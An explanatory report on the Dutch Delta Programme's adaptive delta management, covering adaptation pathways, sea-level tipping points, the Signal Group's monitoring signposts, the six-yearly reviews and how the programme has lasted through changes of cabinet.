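The Delta Programme calls its version of the method *adaptive delta management*. In the fact sheet *Delta scenarios and adaptive Delta Management*, STOWA, the water boards' research foundation, contrasts it with the classical approach, in which engineers often picked one robust solution based on a business-as-usual scenario and a worst case. Adaptive planners try to avoid both raising a dike for a threat that comes much later than expected and failing to raise it in time.

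The approach has four elements. Planners connect today's decisions to the long-term task, build flexibility into the solutions, prepare several strategies they can switch between, and link water projects to other parties' investment plans. If a city is going to rebuild its waterfront anyway, it is cheapest to widen the dike at the same time, even if the dike could wait another fifteen years.

Officials then work in a cycle. They find out where and when objectives fail, map the possible pathways, and decide which measures to take now and which to defer. They write the policy, carry it out and monitor whether the conditions for the next step are approaching, which raises the separate problem of choosing what to monitor.

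To find the dates, the programme uses four delta scenarios, which combine fast or slow climate change with strong or weak economic and population growth. STOWA describes their range as modest and plausible, and acknowledges that conditions in the next century could fall outside it. The programme initially set its upper value for sea level rise at 0.85 metres, well below the Deltacommissie's upper limit of 1.3 metres by 2100, and later raised it to 1 metre.

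The method spread quickly through the programme. In 2011 and 2012 the Rotterdam region tested it, with experts, designers and strategists identifying tipping points in two half-day workshops. The proposal for the delta decisions went to Parliament in September 2014 and contained fourteen pathways, all with a planning horizon of 2100. The Rotterdam map divided the measures into three periods (2015–2030, 2030–2050 and 2050–2100). It marked preparatory actions separately, such as reserving land and studying whether to divide the Rhine's water differently among its branches.

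*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) collects several surveys of how useful the people involved found the approach. In a poll of 645 visitors to the programme's 2013 congress, 72% agreed that the programme had successfully connected short-term decisions with long-term objectives, but only 47% were positive about the use of pathways. In a separate survey, the people who had drawn up the strategies gave the method 4.6 out of 5 for bringing long-term objectives into short-term decisions. They also said determining the tipping points was one of the hardest parts.

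The respondents were mostly insiders, and Bloemen worked for the Delta Commissioner, so the praise is not surprising. The complaint about tipping points is more informative because it concerns the calculation everything else depends on. Peter Glas told Dutch Water Sector's *CAS2021* (2021) that planners had identified the tipping points for all major sea barriers and knew when to start preparing for a given expected rise. That is plausible for barriers, where the objective is clear and the sea level is the main variable. But the timing depends on the expected rise, and by then experts disagreed about how much to expect.

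### What fast Antarctic ice loss does to the time available

In the 2010s, new research suggested that the Antarctic ice sheet could lose ice much faster than earlier projections had assumed. According to *Storylines*, a paper on ways to represent climate uncertainty, projections based on this research led the Delta Programme to commission a study of the consequences for the Netherlands.

Haasnoot and colleagues published the results in 2020 and concluded that many coastal defences could become inadequate after 2050. *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* (De Botselier, Groen and colleagues, 2025) starts from that conclusion.

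The 2020 study used projections in which floating ice breaks up and the tall ice cliffs behind it collapse. In these projections, the sea along the Dutch coast rises by a median of 1.1 metres by 2100 with moderate emissions, and by 1.95 metres with high emissions, with an upper end of about 3 metres. The researchers treated these as low-probability what-if scenarios and acknowledged that scientists disagree about how likely they are. The new projections are very similar to the ones the programme already used until 2050, then diverge sharply.

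In the high-emission case, the Maeslant barrier reaches the limit of one closure a year in about 2060 instead of 2075. With 30 years for planning and building, the cabinet would have to choose the barrier's successor by about 2030. Raising the closing level first may no longer be worthwhile, because it would help for only a very short time. The Eastern Scheldt barrier, which its designers expected to close about once a year, would close 45 times a year at 1 metre of sea level rise and almost permanently at 1.3 metres.

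Sand has a limit too. The Netherlands adds about 12 million cubic metres a year to its coast, and it can increase the amount from one year to the next. Because of this flexibility, Bloemen and colleagues thought it neither possible nor necessary to determine a tipping point for that strategy. But the amount needed depends on how fast the sea rises:

- at 10 millimetres a year, three to four times as much as now
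- at 14 millimetres, five times
- at 60 millimetres, which the high-emission case reaches around the end of the century, twenty times

The North Sea may not have enough sand that is practical to extract, and wind farms, shipping and leftover wartime explosives get in the way. The tidal flats of the Wadden Sea start to drown earlier, when sea level rises by between 6 and 10 millimetres a year. So sand does seem to have a tipping point, which depends on how fast the sea rises instead of how high.

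The study finds more generally that each measure lasts for a shorter time when the sea rises faster. A defence designed for half a metre of extra sea-level rise could last about 65 years if the rise is slow and only about 10 if it is fast. If a step lasts 10 years and takes 30 years to prepare, engineers have to work on three successive steps at once. The alternative is to build for 2 or 3 metres in one go, before anyone knows whether the country will need it. With other projections available by 2020, the later steps would last about 35 and 25 years instead of 20 and 10, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

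In the fast scenario, some of the intermediate measures are no longer worth taking, so the map changes. This undermines part of the original argument for the method, because the government can keep the same map only if a new scenario changes nothing but the dates.

Current projections are higher than the range the programme used. De Botselier and colleagues cite the Dutch meteorological institute KNMI for a sea-level rise of up to 1.2 metres along the Dutch coast by 2100 with high emissions, and of more than 2 metres if Antarctic melting accelerates. Even the lower figure is above the 1-metre limit.

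### Fresh water and the missing objective

The method cannot estimate when a policy will fail unless failure has been defined. The lack of a definition has held up work on fresh water, where Kwadijk and colleagues expected problems first. According to Bloemen and colleagues, the programme temporarily stopped trying to work out when the next generation of freshwater measures would be needed, because the policy objectives were too vague to give even an approximate date.

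Dikes and barriers have numerical standards, but if the government has not said how often farmers in the west may go without fresh water, any summer shortage can count as bad luck, and the damage done by a budget cut is hard to prove. The lack of a clear freshwater objective probably made the cuts of October 2026 easier to make.

Jeuken and te Linde replied to an early form of this objection. They had noticed that people often argue about thresholds and sometimes never set any, but they considered the argument useful because it forces people to decide what they find unacceptable. When the parties cannot agree, analysts can calculate when each of several thresholds would be reached. This helps start a discussion but doesn't produce a trigger, because each party can keep using the threshold that suits it.

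### Objectives that give way

A government can also postpone a tipping point by lowering its ambitions. The Potsdam climate institute's *Adaptation Turning Points* calls this an often overlooked strategy, in which people accept the change and adjust their objectives. Jeuken and te Linde wrote that in rich countries it is rarely impossible to continue a strategy. The limit usually depends on how much effort society is willing to make, so it can shift.

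This is a serious weakness in a system meant to make governments act. Raising the closing level of the Maeslant barrier is a technical measure, but it also lowers the standard of protection for people who live outside the dikes. The relaxed standards for the Wadden Islands are a more favourable example, because they followed from new evidence.

One reply is that it would be foolish never to relax an objective. If keeping a polder free of salt costs more than the crops are worth, farmers may be better off growing crops that tolerate salt. Jeuken and te Linde allow for this by treating a change of objective as one of the possible measures, so that it appears on the map next to the dams and pumps, with its costs and the people who would bear them. That is far better than quietly dropping the objective when it becomes expensive. However, it works only if the objective was already written down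 and someone outside the ministry can see the change, as Parliament could with the islands.

### Waiting and delay

Adaptive planning gives politicians a respectable reason to wait. Jeuken and te Linde reported the criticism that the method encourages people to act only when they have to. They answered that tipping points are only one tool in a wider study, and that knowing about them in advance makes it easier to act early. It can also make sense to change strategy long before the current one fails, for example because another would be cheaper or better for nature.

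That answer is right about the method but less convincing about the politics. De Botselier and colleagues observed that the programme's 2021 review made no significant changes to its guidance for 2050, despite the 2020 findings, and that the plans left out retreating inland and building seaward. From policy documents and interviews with 13 experts, they concluded that the existing approach partly sustains itself. For example, sand becomes cheaper per cubic metre as the country uses more of it, which makes the alternatives look worse.

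Their evidence does not prove that the government was stalling. The 2020 study also concluded that the present strategy is adequate until about 2050, so leaving the measures for that period unchanged was defensible. The government's position is weaker on the decisions that must be made before 2050 because the works take decades to build.

Waiting can also look cheaper than it is, because a smaller project may need an upgrade later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large barrier costs €10 billion now, while a smaller one costs €6 billion, plus €7 billion for an upgrade if the sea rises fast. Without discounting, the smaller barrier is cheaper on average if the probability of needing the upgrade is below 4/7, or about 57%. Economists use real options analysis for such comparisons, but STOWA points out that it requires a probability for each scenario, and planners want flexibility because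 they are unsure of those probabilities.

If the upgrade comes 30 years later and the Ministry of Finance discounts future costs at 3% a year, the €7 billion counts as only €2.9 billion today. Starting with the small barrier then costs €8.9 billion, against €10 billion for the alternative, even if the upgrade is certain. Under these assumptions, the small first step is cheaper no matter how fast the sea rises. Bloemen and colleagues had a related worry that, because pathways usually begin with small measures and leave the drastic ones to the end, each small investment makes the existing system harder to abandon. They suggested writing off such investments over shorter periods and comparing the costs of whole pathways, including the cost of switching.

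Leaving a decision open also affects other people's plans. As long as the government has not promised more fresh water, farmers have a reason not to expand in ways that depend on it, which is useful. But Bloemen and colleagues noted that a firm refusal would give companies a stronger reason to invest in water purification or salt-resistant crops.

The slack calculation is the best reply to the charge of delay because it lets others check whether waiting for more information is justified. Waiting is reasonable if there is slack left and the missing information is likely to arrive before it runs out. The second condition is hard to meet for the Maeslant barrier. If the fast scenario is true, the cabinet has to choose a successor by about 2030, but the fast and slow sea level projections hardly differ before 2050. Measurements at the Dutch coast will not show in time which projection is right,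 so the cabinet would have to decide on other evidence, such as changes in the Antarctic ice, or accept the risk that the new barrier comes too late.

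## How signals are monitored and the strategy is reviewed

Measurements at the Dutch coast will not show in time how fast the sea will rise, so the Delta Programme has to look for other evidence that a tipping point is getting closer. Since 2017, a panel of experts called the Signal Group has advised the Delta Commissioner on developments that might affect the strategy. Every six years, the programme's partners also reassess all the delta decisions and regional strategies together. Both procedures have produced clear warnings, but it is much harder to find a case in which a warning led to construction.

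### The Signal Group

The group started with ten experts. The Delta Programme now lists fifteen, plus an observer from the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management. The experts come from the meteorological institute KNMI, Deltares, Wageningen University & Research, Statistics Netherlands (CBS), the environmental assessment agency PBL and Rijkswaterstaat. The public-health institute RIVM and the Social and Cultural Planning Office (SCP) joined more recently, after an external evaluation prompted the group to look at social and economic change as well as the physical water system. Arthur Petersen of University College London chairs the group.

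The group is close to the people it advises. Its secretary works for the commissioner, and Rijkswaterstaat is part of the ministry. That helps a warning reach the right person, but it could also make an awkward warning harder to write. Having a chair from a foreign university offers some protection against this.

The group usually gives its advice in the autumn. According to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*, representatives of each region and theme discuss the findings, and the yearly programme reports them and their possible effect on the strategies. The programme goes to Parliament in September, so a warning written in October reaches it about eleven months later. That delay is acceptable because the sea rises only a few millimetres a year.

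The Signal Group has no basis in the Delta Act, which Parliament passed six years before the group existed. The cabinet must explain what it did with the commissioner's advice, but the act doesn't require the commissioner to explain what he did with the group's. He could leave out a warning, though somebody would probably notice because the group publishes its advice. The published list includes advice for every year from 2018 to 2022 and for 2024, but none for 2023, when the second six-yearly review began. One missing year does little harm, but it suggests that the yearly advice is a custom that can lapse.

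The Signal Group is part of a wider system called "Monitoring, Knowledge, Action". Each year the programme assesses whether the work is on schedule, whether new developments justify changing earlier decisions, whether the partners tackle related problems together, and whether enough people take part. The Signal Group deals with new developments, while a separate group checks whether the measures are on schedule and effective.

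### How the programme chose its signposts

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the programme decided what to monitor. Haasnoot and van 't Klooster are members of the group, and van Alphen worked for the commissioner.

Most monitoring of adaptation plans looks back, and asks whether the authorities did what they had planned and whether it worked. An adaptive plan also needs monitoring that looks ahead, to find out when the next measure is due and whether it is still the right one. Haasnoot and colleagues set out five steps:

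1. Identify the main decisions, tipping points and assumptions in the plan.
2. List the developments that could force one of those decisions or make an assumption false.
3. Choose signposts for these developments.
4. Test whether each signpost would give a reliable signal early enough.
5. Select a combination that will also convince the people who have to act.

The plan assumes, for example, that the Rhine can carry at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because at higher flows the river floods in Germany first. If Germany strengthened its dikes, more water could reach the Netherlands even without further climate change. The group therefore has to follow German flood policy as well as the weather.

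The Signal Group uses eight indicators, and the 2019 edition of the Deltaprogramma has an appendix about them. The overview that Haasnoot and colleagues published in the same period also has eight headings, which probably correspond to the official indicators:

| Development | Main signposts | Examples of additional signposts |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | Projected rise at the Dutch coast; sand added each year; closures of storm surge barriers; winter days when the IJsselmeer cannot drain | Measured global mean sea level; alarms at the barriers |
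| River flow | Projected extreme high and low flows of the Rhine and Meuse | Average summer flow; extremes in ten rivers in north-western Europe |
| Land use and population | Projected development to 2050 | |
| Drought | Largest yearly shortfall of rain against evaporation | Groundwater levels; drought damage; more sprinkler systems on farms |
| Salinisation | How often and for how long freshwater inlets close | Highest salt level at the inlets |
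| Flooding from rain | Frequency and intensity of extreme rain | Estimated damage |
| Heat | Days above 30°C and nights above 20°C | Deaths during hot days and nights |
| Knowledge and innovation | New estimates of damage, costs and dike strength | |

The overview also assigns responsibility for monitoring most signposts. The Signal Group follows the projections, while the regional parts of the programme count barrier closures and inlet stops. Without this division of work, a regional office could have the relevant figure for years before anyone in The Hague asked for it. Hermans and colleagues had already examined in 2017 who should monitor what, and for whom.

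Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish environment signposts, which measure causes of change such as global temperature, from performance signposts, which use measures such as flood damage to show whether the system still does its job. Environment signposts tend to give an earlier and clearer signal. Flood damage is more convincing to politicians, but it depends on many things, and floods are too rare for damage to reveal much of a trend.

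The amount of sand added to the coast is a signpost that illustrates the difficulty. It increases when the sea rises faster, but it also depends on how much sand the government chooses to pay for. If a cabinet cut the sand budget while sea level rise was accelerating, the amount could fall.

### How long the sea takes to give a signal

To estimate when a statistical test would detect the change, researchers generated artificial series of weather, river flow and sea level, some for the present climate and some for a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. In half of the series, the rain shortfall showed a significant trend between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took until 2035 to 2045 to show one. Sea level was likely to show one earlier, on average before 2035.

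Sea level is one of the better climate signposts, but it is still slow to show a change. Wind can push water towards the coast or away from it, so the average level at a Dutch gauge varies from year to year by far more than the yearly rise. Much of this local variation cancels out in the global average. The overview therefore lists measured global sea level as an additional signpost, on the grounds that it gives an earlier signal than sea level at the Dutch coast.

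A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the rate of rise jumps from 2 to 4 millimetres a year and analysts try to detect the extra 2 millimetres. If a single year's average typically deviates from the trend by *σ*, the uncertainty in the measured rate after *n* years is roughly:

*σ* × √(12 / (*n*³ − *n*))

The analysts report a signal when the extra rise is large enough compared with this uncertainty. How large depends on how often they will accept a false alarm. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a signal strong if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, moderate at 5% to 15%, and weak up to 25%. With an invented *σ* of 25 millimetres for the Dutch coast and 10 millimetres for the global average, the number of years needed for an even chance of detection is:

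| | Strong signal (5%) | Moderate signal (15%) | Weak signal (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch coast | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| Global average | 10 | 7 | 6 |

If the government waits for a strong signal at the coast and then needs 30 years to plan and build, the new barrier opens 48 years after the sea started rising faster. If it acts on a weak signal from the global average, the barrier opens after 36 years, but the weak test raises a false alarm one time in four when nothing has changed. Both delays would probably be longer in practice, because the sea is more likely to accelerate gradually than to jump to a new rate, and a gradual change is harder to detect.

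Haasnoot and colleagues think the certainty required of a signal should depend on the decision. Building a large barrier in response to a false alarm would waste billions, so the government would normally want a strong signal first. But if the project takes 20 to 30 years and delay would be dangerous, they think the government can act on a weak signal that projections support. They consider a weak signal enough for research and preparation, which cost little, and they acknowledge that for some measures waiting for any signal is too risky.

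### What makes a signpost informative

A Delft-led team gave this trade-off a more exact form. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, proposed judging each signpost by two criteria:

informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how closely the signpost follows the uncertainty that matters for the plan. Observability is how well the available data reveal the signpost's true value. Because the two are multiplied, a signpost that fails completely on either is useless.

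Their own example is a river dike that has to withstand the flood expected once in a hundred years. The size of that flood is perfectly relevant but almost unobservable, because nobody can estimate it from a few decades of data and notice in time that it is changing. They suggest tracking the flood that the river exceeds about once in ten years, which is less relevant but much easier to measure.

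Closures of the Maeslant barrier have the same problem. They are highly relevant, but at one storm closure in 15 years, Rijkswaterstaat can expect only two in 30 years, or four if the rate doubled. Even at the original rate, there is about a 14% chance of four or more closures in 30 years, so four would be only a moderate signal. The overview therefore adds closing alarms, which occur more often than closures and so probably show a trend earlier.

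Raso and colleagues also judge the set of signposts as a whole by its completeness, meaning that it covers every uncertainty that could make the plan fail, and its parsimony, meaning that it does so with as few signposts as possible. Two uncertainties can share a signpost if the response to both is the same. At Gouda, for example, counting inlet closures is enough as long as the response is always to bring in water from upstream. But if the government has to choose between storing more river water and keeping salt out at the river mouth, it needs to know whether low rivers or a high sea is causing more of the closures.

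Extra signposts can also mislead. If two of them depend on the same thing, the second appears to confirm the first without adding any evidence. This is a danger with sea-level projections, because several institutes may publish higher numbers based on the same study of the Antarctic ice. A reader who counts the reports will then think the evidence is stronger than it is. Haasnoot and colleagues advise correcting for such overlap.

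Raso and colleagues tested their criteria on an invented flood policy for the Niger River, so their paper does not show how well the Dutch system performs. They also make a good case for occasionally breaking their own rule on parsimony, because an apparently unnecessary signpost may reveal something that none of the existing explanations covers. That would be a reason to reconsider the plan itself.

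### Signposts without triggers

The Signal Group's signposts have no fixed threshold values, unlike the dike standards, which set a number at which the owner must act. Strictly speaking, the Dutch strategy therefore has no triggers at this level. Haasnoot and colleagues explain that for the Delta Programme, a signal means that experts have observed a trend or a change in frequency.

There are good reasons for this. Some signposts, such as new studies, can't be expressed as a number, and signposts and their critical values change with new information. A fixed number could also be badly wrong. If the programme had written a threshold for barrier closures into an agreement in 2015, it would probably have used sea-level scenarios that are now out of date.

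The drawback is that every signal starts a new discussion about whether to act, among the same people, with the same reasons for delay. As a compromise, the programme could have agreed on a value at which the minister must present a decision to Parliament, without fixing what the decision should be.

Some participants also questioned the need for a Signal Group, arguing that the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. Several had no interest in the details of the monitoring. The designers responded by shortening their original long lists, separating the signposts users need to know from those that help analysts, and writing down the reason for each one. They took the idea of a short list with reasons from the Thames plan, which has ten indicators. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, knowing the reasons made people more willing to accept the system. But their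 acceptance is weak evidence of how they will respond when the system produces bad news.

### The 2017 warning about the sea

In its first year the group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating. This is the best-documented signal so far:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | The programme publishes the early warning |
| 2018 | Haasnoot and colleagues report more research but no faster or different measures |
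| 2019 | The minister starts the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme, which runs for several years |
| September 2020 | The first six-yearly review appears |
| Mid-2023 | The second review begins |
| September 2026 | The commissioner advises starting preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier |

The warning came mainly from new research and projections rather than from gauges on the Dutch coast. In its first assessments, the programme judged the strength of a signal by whether both model results and observations supported it and whether theory could explain it. Model results supported possible rapid ice loss in Antarctica, but the explanation was contested and there was hardly any evidence yet from the Dutch coast. By the programme's method, this was a weak signal, for which the recommended response is further research.

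Nine years is still a long time between a warning and the advice to start preparing. The research was useful, because choosing the wrong successor would be very expensive, but it took up most of the time before 2030, the decision date in the fast scenario. The advice came before that date, which is the clearest sign that the system works. A cabinet decision by then would be stronger evidence.

The Signal Group gave a second warning in 2017, about heavier rain and the floods it causes. The response looks quite different from the response to the first warning. By early 2020 Parliament had allowed the Delta Fund to pay for local measures against this flooding. There is no proof that the warning led to this, since the programme already had a policy on climate-proof land use and residents already knew that their cellars were flooding. Local measures are also much quicker to build than a storm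 surge barrier, so there was less reason to study them first.

Fresh water shows a similar pattern. After the severe drought of 2018, the state, the water boards and other authorities set aside €800 million for 2021 to 2027, to pay for measures such as water buffers and streams that meander again. According to the Deltaprogramma, these measures made the shortages of summer 2026 considerably less severe. Near Gouda, the authorities have been enlarging the capacity of the emergency supply channel from about 7 to about 15 cubic metres a second, and may later increase it to 24. The enlargement to 15 was already in the plan, so it was not a response to a signal. The signposts should prompt decisions like the later increase, but there is no agreed number of inlet closures that would trigger it.

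The group's signals have clearly led to research and may have contributed to the rain measures, but nothing here shows that a signal has by itself led to construction. Visible damage seems to have brought funding faster than projections did, although a handful of cases is too few to be sure.

### The first six-yearly review

The yearly programme can adjust a strategy at any time, but the review (*herijking*) is a full reassessment. It is meant to establish whether developments inside or outside the programme require different delta decisions or regional strategies, and to propose the changes. The partners then have an up-to-date set of decisions, including the smaller adjustments made in earlier years.

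The first review ran from 2018 to 2020. Its proposals appeared in the 2021 edition of the Deltaprogramma (2020), whose title translates as "working steadily on course towards a climate-proof Netherlands". The review kept the overall direction but updated the decisions, developed the regional strategies further, linked them to other national transitions and set an agenda for the next six years.

De Botselier and colleagues criticised this review for changing almost nothing in the guidance for 2050. This is partly excusable, because the minister had started the sea-level research only in 2019, and a review that reported in September 2020 could use very little of it. A signal that arrives just before a review can easily be left until the next one, six years later.

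### The second review

The second review began in mid-2023. In 2025 the partners described the options and sorted the decisions into those needed now, those that could wait until the next review and those that could wait longer. Verdaas gave the results to Karremans on 7 September 2026, and they became the basis of the 2027 programme, which was published on Budget Day, 15 September.

This time the conclusion was that continuing on the present course is not an option. According to the Deltaprogramma (2025), measures in the main water system still make sense but can no longer solve the problem alone, so regional waters and land use have to change as well. "We are not going to make it with technology alone," Verdaas said, in the English version quoted by IamExpat.

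The reviewers did not throw out the old strategy. HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a summary by the water board for the northern part of North Holland, explains that they identified where existing choices still hold, where they can be improved, where they need adjusting and where the partners should prepare alternatives. The main proposals can be grouped as follows:

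| Subject | Continue | Change or prepare now |
|---|---|---|
| Coast and barriers | Add sand | Prepare a successor to the Maeslant barrier; keep sand available; gain experience with natural build-up of sand and silt |
| Rivers and lakes | Strengthen dikes | Reserve land along all large waters; widen rivers at bottlenecks; add large pumps at IJmuiden and later at the Afsluitdijk |
| Fresh water | Store and save water in the regions | Enlarge the IJsselmeer supply step by step; set goals for how much water should be available |
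| Land use | Repeat local stress tests | Accept that some areas turn salty; farm differently there; set goals for climate adaptation and monitor them |

Several of these proposals affect people who previously could leave water management to engineers. Half of the country depends on the IJsselmeer for fresh water when there is no rain. Letting the lake's level vary more would increase the supply, but water boards would have to alter their inlets and marinas would have to adapt so that boats could still reach the jetties at low water. The bulb-growing area, the coast of North Holland and low parts of Friesland and Groningen face changes in land use. The review also puts pressure on plans to build houses in low-lying polders.

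For choices that are not yet necessary or possible, the review introduced a development agenda, supported by a research agenda. A third agenda is meant to bring the agreements into the policies of the state, provinces, municipalities and water boards. This is a sensible way to handle long lead times, because it makes someone responsible for preparing a decision long before it is due. But it also creates more documents, and the partners could easily move an item from one agenda to the next without deciding anything.

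The Deltaprogramma (2026) states only that the authorities should prepare in time for the end of the barriers' life in the second half of the century and work out the choices. At the current interval, the next review would report in September 2032, two years after the latest decision date for the Maeslant barrier in the fast scenario. The programme may change a strategy in any year, but no rule requires it to act before the review, so the timing depends on the commissioner and the minister.

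### The money and the missing freshwater goal

Budget Day gave an early indication of the review's effect. In Westerwolde Actueel's *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027* (2026), the province of Groningen observed that the cabinet attached great importance to flood safety but was making less money available in the longer term for climate adaptation, fresh water and integrated water policy. The programme had just called for more effort on these three subjects. Groningen has a financial interest in this, but the October cuts also reduced spending on drought and water quality.

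The cabinet funded the pumping station at IJmuiden, but this is not clearly the first construction to follow from a review. The ministry's announcement in Blik op Nieuws presented it as part of a programme to renew ageing infrastructure. The pumps protect about four million people and needed work anyway. The review may have helped to put them near the top of the list, but wear is a simpler argument for funding than sea level rise. In November, after discussing the choices with regional authorities, Karremans still gave ageing infrastructure as the reason, in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet en regio geven verdere invulling aan prioritering* (2026).

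The vague freshwater objective also leaves a gap in the monitoring, because the Signal Group can count inlet closures but has no goal to compare them with. Four days before Verdaas presented the review, the Algemene Rekenkamer called the freshwater programme's goal abstract and concluded that the minister was giving the policy too little direction while drought damage kept adding up. It documented losses for nature, farming, shipping and industry.

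The 2027 programme proposes to fix this by publishing expected water shortages and setting goals for water availability. If the goals include a number, such as how many days each summer the Gouda inlet may be closed, a member of parliament can compare it with the actual closures and ask the minister to explain any difference.

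## What kept the programme going through changes of government

A numerical freshwater goal would help Parliament only if the programme outlasted the cabinet that adopted the goal. The Netherlands has changed cabinet six times since the programme began in 2010, and the commissioner, the yearly report, the flood standards and the monitoring are still in place. The Delta Act may not fully explain this continuity, because Dutch flood policy had strong support long before the act, and some important things did change with the cabinets.

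### Six cabinets since 2010

The cabinet that created the commissioner's post, under Jan Peter Balkenende, left office on 14 October 2010. These are its successors, named after their prime ministers:

| Cabinet and parties | In office | Kept or added | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutte I (VVD, CDA, with PVV support) | 14 Oct 2010 – 5 Nov 2012 | Commissioner and yearly report; Delta Act | Timing of the act, which had to wait for this cabinet |
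| Rutte II (VVD, PvdA) | 5 Nov 2012 – 26 Oct 2017 | Delta decisions; new flood standards; Signal Group | Responsibility for the work, which went back to ministries and regions |
| Rutte III (VVD, CDA, D66, ChristenUnie) | 26 Oct 2017 – 10 Jan 2022 | First six-yearly review | Purpose of the fund, now including floods from heavy rain |
| Rutte IV (same four parties) | 10 Jan 2022 – 2 July 2024 | Third commissioner; start of the second review | Standards, from an act to a decree; more weight for water in land use |
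| Schoof (PVV, VVD, NSC, BBB) | 2 July 2024 – 23 Feb 2026 | Yearly report; 2050 deadline for the dikes | Less weight for water in land use; proposals to relax some standards |
| Jetten (D66, VVD, CDA) | since 23 Feb 2026 | Results of the second review | More money for maintenance, less for drought and water quality |

The clearest reversal was in land use. In November 2022 Harbers, the minister in Rutte IV, announced that water and soil would guide decisions about where and how to build. The Schoof cabinet weakened this to "taking account of" water and soil.

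The six changes of cabinet were also a weaker test of the programme than they might seem. The VVD, a conservative-liberal party, sat in all six cabinets and supplied the minister responsible for water in five of them. Only the Schoof cabinet gave the post to other parties, first to Madlener of Wilders's PVV and then to Tieman of the farmers' party BBB. For about fourteen of the sixteen years, a minister who wanted to drop the programme would have had to disown the work of their own party.

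The Schoof cabinet is therefore the most informative case. The PVV had campaigned in 2023 to scrap Dutch climate legislation. Eleven weeks after taking office, the PVV minister Madlener sent Parliament a Delta Programme. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen, Verdaas wrote in the covering letter that climate change was putting the delta under growing pressure. The procedure worked even though the minister had little political reason to welcome the message. But he gave up nothing by passing on a letter, and the same cabinet then backed away from the advice on land use, where following it would have required sacrifices.

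### What each part did when the cabinet changed

The commissioner stays in office when a new minister arrives, so he can carry plans and knowledge across an election. Commissioners have stayed on through all six changes of cabinet, Kuijken through three, Glas through one and Verdaas through two. Each new cabinet started with a commissioner who had been in the job for at least seven months. Some of this was luck, since both handovers between commissioners resulted from a retirement and could have coincided with a change of cabinet.

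People in the sector value this continuity. Bloemen and colleagues report a survey of visitors to the 2013 congress in which 86% thought it important that the commissioner watch over the link between short-term decisions and long-term objectives, and 80% thought it important that he ensure long-term options stay open. These answers show what the sector hoped for from the office, but not whether it delivered.

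There is better evidence that the yearly report helped keep the programme going. The Delta Act ties the report to the budget, which the constitution requires every September, even from a cabinet that has resigned and is serving as caretaker. Caretaker cabinets submitted six of the seventeen editions between 2010 and 2026 (in 2010, 2012, 2017, 2021, 2023 and 2025). A report with a separate deadline could easily have been delayed in some of those years.

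A caretaker cabinet can send the report, but it tends to leave the difficult choices to its successor, as Tieman did with the new sluices for the IJsselmeer. When a House committee debated the Delta Fund's budget with him on 2 February 2026, he had three weeks left in office and the next cabinet's coalition agreement was three days old. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), the chair let members speak in order of party size because, she said, there was no coalition or opposition at the time. The debate took place as planned, but Tieman could promise the members very little.

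A cabinet that wants to save money can postpone work on a weak dike, but it cannot declare the dike adequate without publicly changing the flood standard. The 2017 standards have applied under five cabinets, and none has tried to lower them across the board. Still, a standard can remain in force for decades while dikes fall short of it, as happened with the 1960s standards.

The programme has a separate fund, which makes cuts visible, and every cabinet has kept paying into it. However, the law does not fix the amount, and inflation has reduced the fund's value.

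The Signal Group has survived four changes of cabinet, although it has no legal basis and any commissioner could have let it lapse. This counts against the view that the law kept the programme going. The group costs little, and it reports to the commissioner, who has more use for an early warning than a minister with a tight budget has.

Most of the parts that survived changes of government cost little. A small office, a yearly document, a list of numbers and a panel of fifteen experts take almost nothing away from other policies, so a new cabinet has little to gain by abolishing them. The parts that changed either cost a lot of money or restrict what others may do with their land. If the design had shielded flood policy from elections, it should have protected those parts too. The best counterexample is the dike programme, which is expensive and has continued under every cabinet, though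 at about half the required pace.

### Explanations older than the Delta Act

The OECD's *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (2014) is the main outside assessment of the system. The OECD, which reviews the policies of its mostly rich member countries, consulted more than 150 people in the Netherlands and had experts from Britain, the United States, South Africa and Portugal check the work. It described the system's record as excellent and found that the system provided a solid basis for managing water "with limited political interference".

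The Dutch minister commissioned the review in 2012 together with Peter Glas, then chair of the water boards' association and later Delta Commissioner. The review nevertheless criticised the lack of independent monitoring of costs and performance.

In its review, the OECD praised the governance of the Delta Programme but attributed the lack of interference to older arrangements, namely elected water boards with a narrow task and their own taxes, and the practice of charging users what the service costs. The Delta Act had been in force for only two years at the time, so the review is better evidence of the water boards' effect than of the commissioner's.

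A water board can raise its own taxes without waiting for a coalition agreement or for a national minister to find the money. On 26 November 2026 the board of Hollandse Delta, which serves just over a million people on the islands south of Rotterdam, adopted a budget of about €310 million for 2027. It will raise its tax by an average of 10%, according to Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026). A tenant living alone will pay €272, €24 more than in 2026, and a farm with 60 hectares will pay €960 more.

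Even so, the board is postponing some work to keep the tax from rising further. It gives priority to safety and essential installations, while some studies will start later or cover less. When money is short, the tax funding is more secure for dikes than for the research that monitoring depends on. The boards' role also does not explain why the national parts of the programme survived. Hollandse Delta can strengthen a dike along the Oude Maas, but replacing the Maeslant barrier will not be its job.

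The boards were not entirely safe from national politics either. Fifty years of mergers had reduced them from 2,650 to 24 by the time of the review. The government was then planning to merge provinces, and the OECD noted that the merged provinces might take over some of the boards' tasks.

Politicians themselves tend to credit the memory of the 1953 flood for the programme's survival. The February 2026 debate took place the day after the yearly commemoration. Pieter Grinwis of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, told the committee that the programme had started in 2010 to prevent another such flood. He also worried that the country had become complacent.

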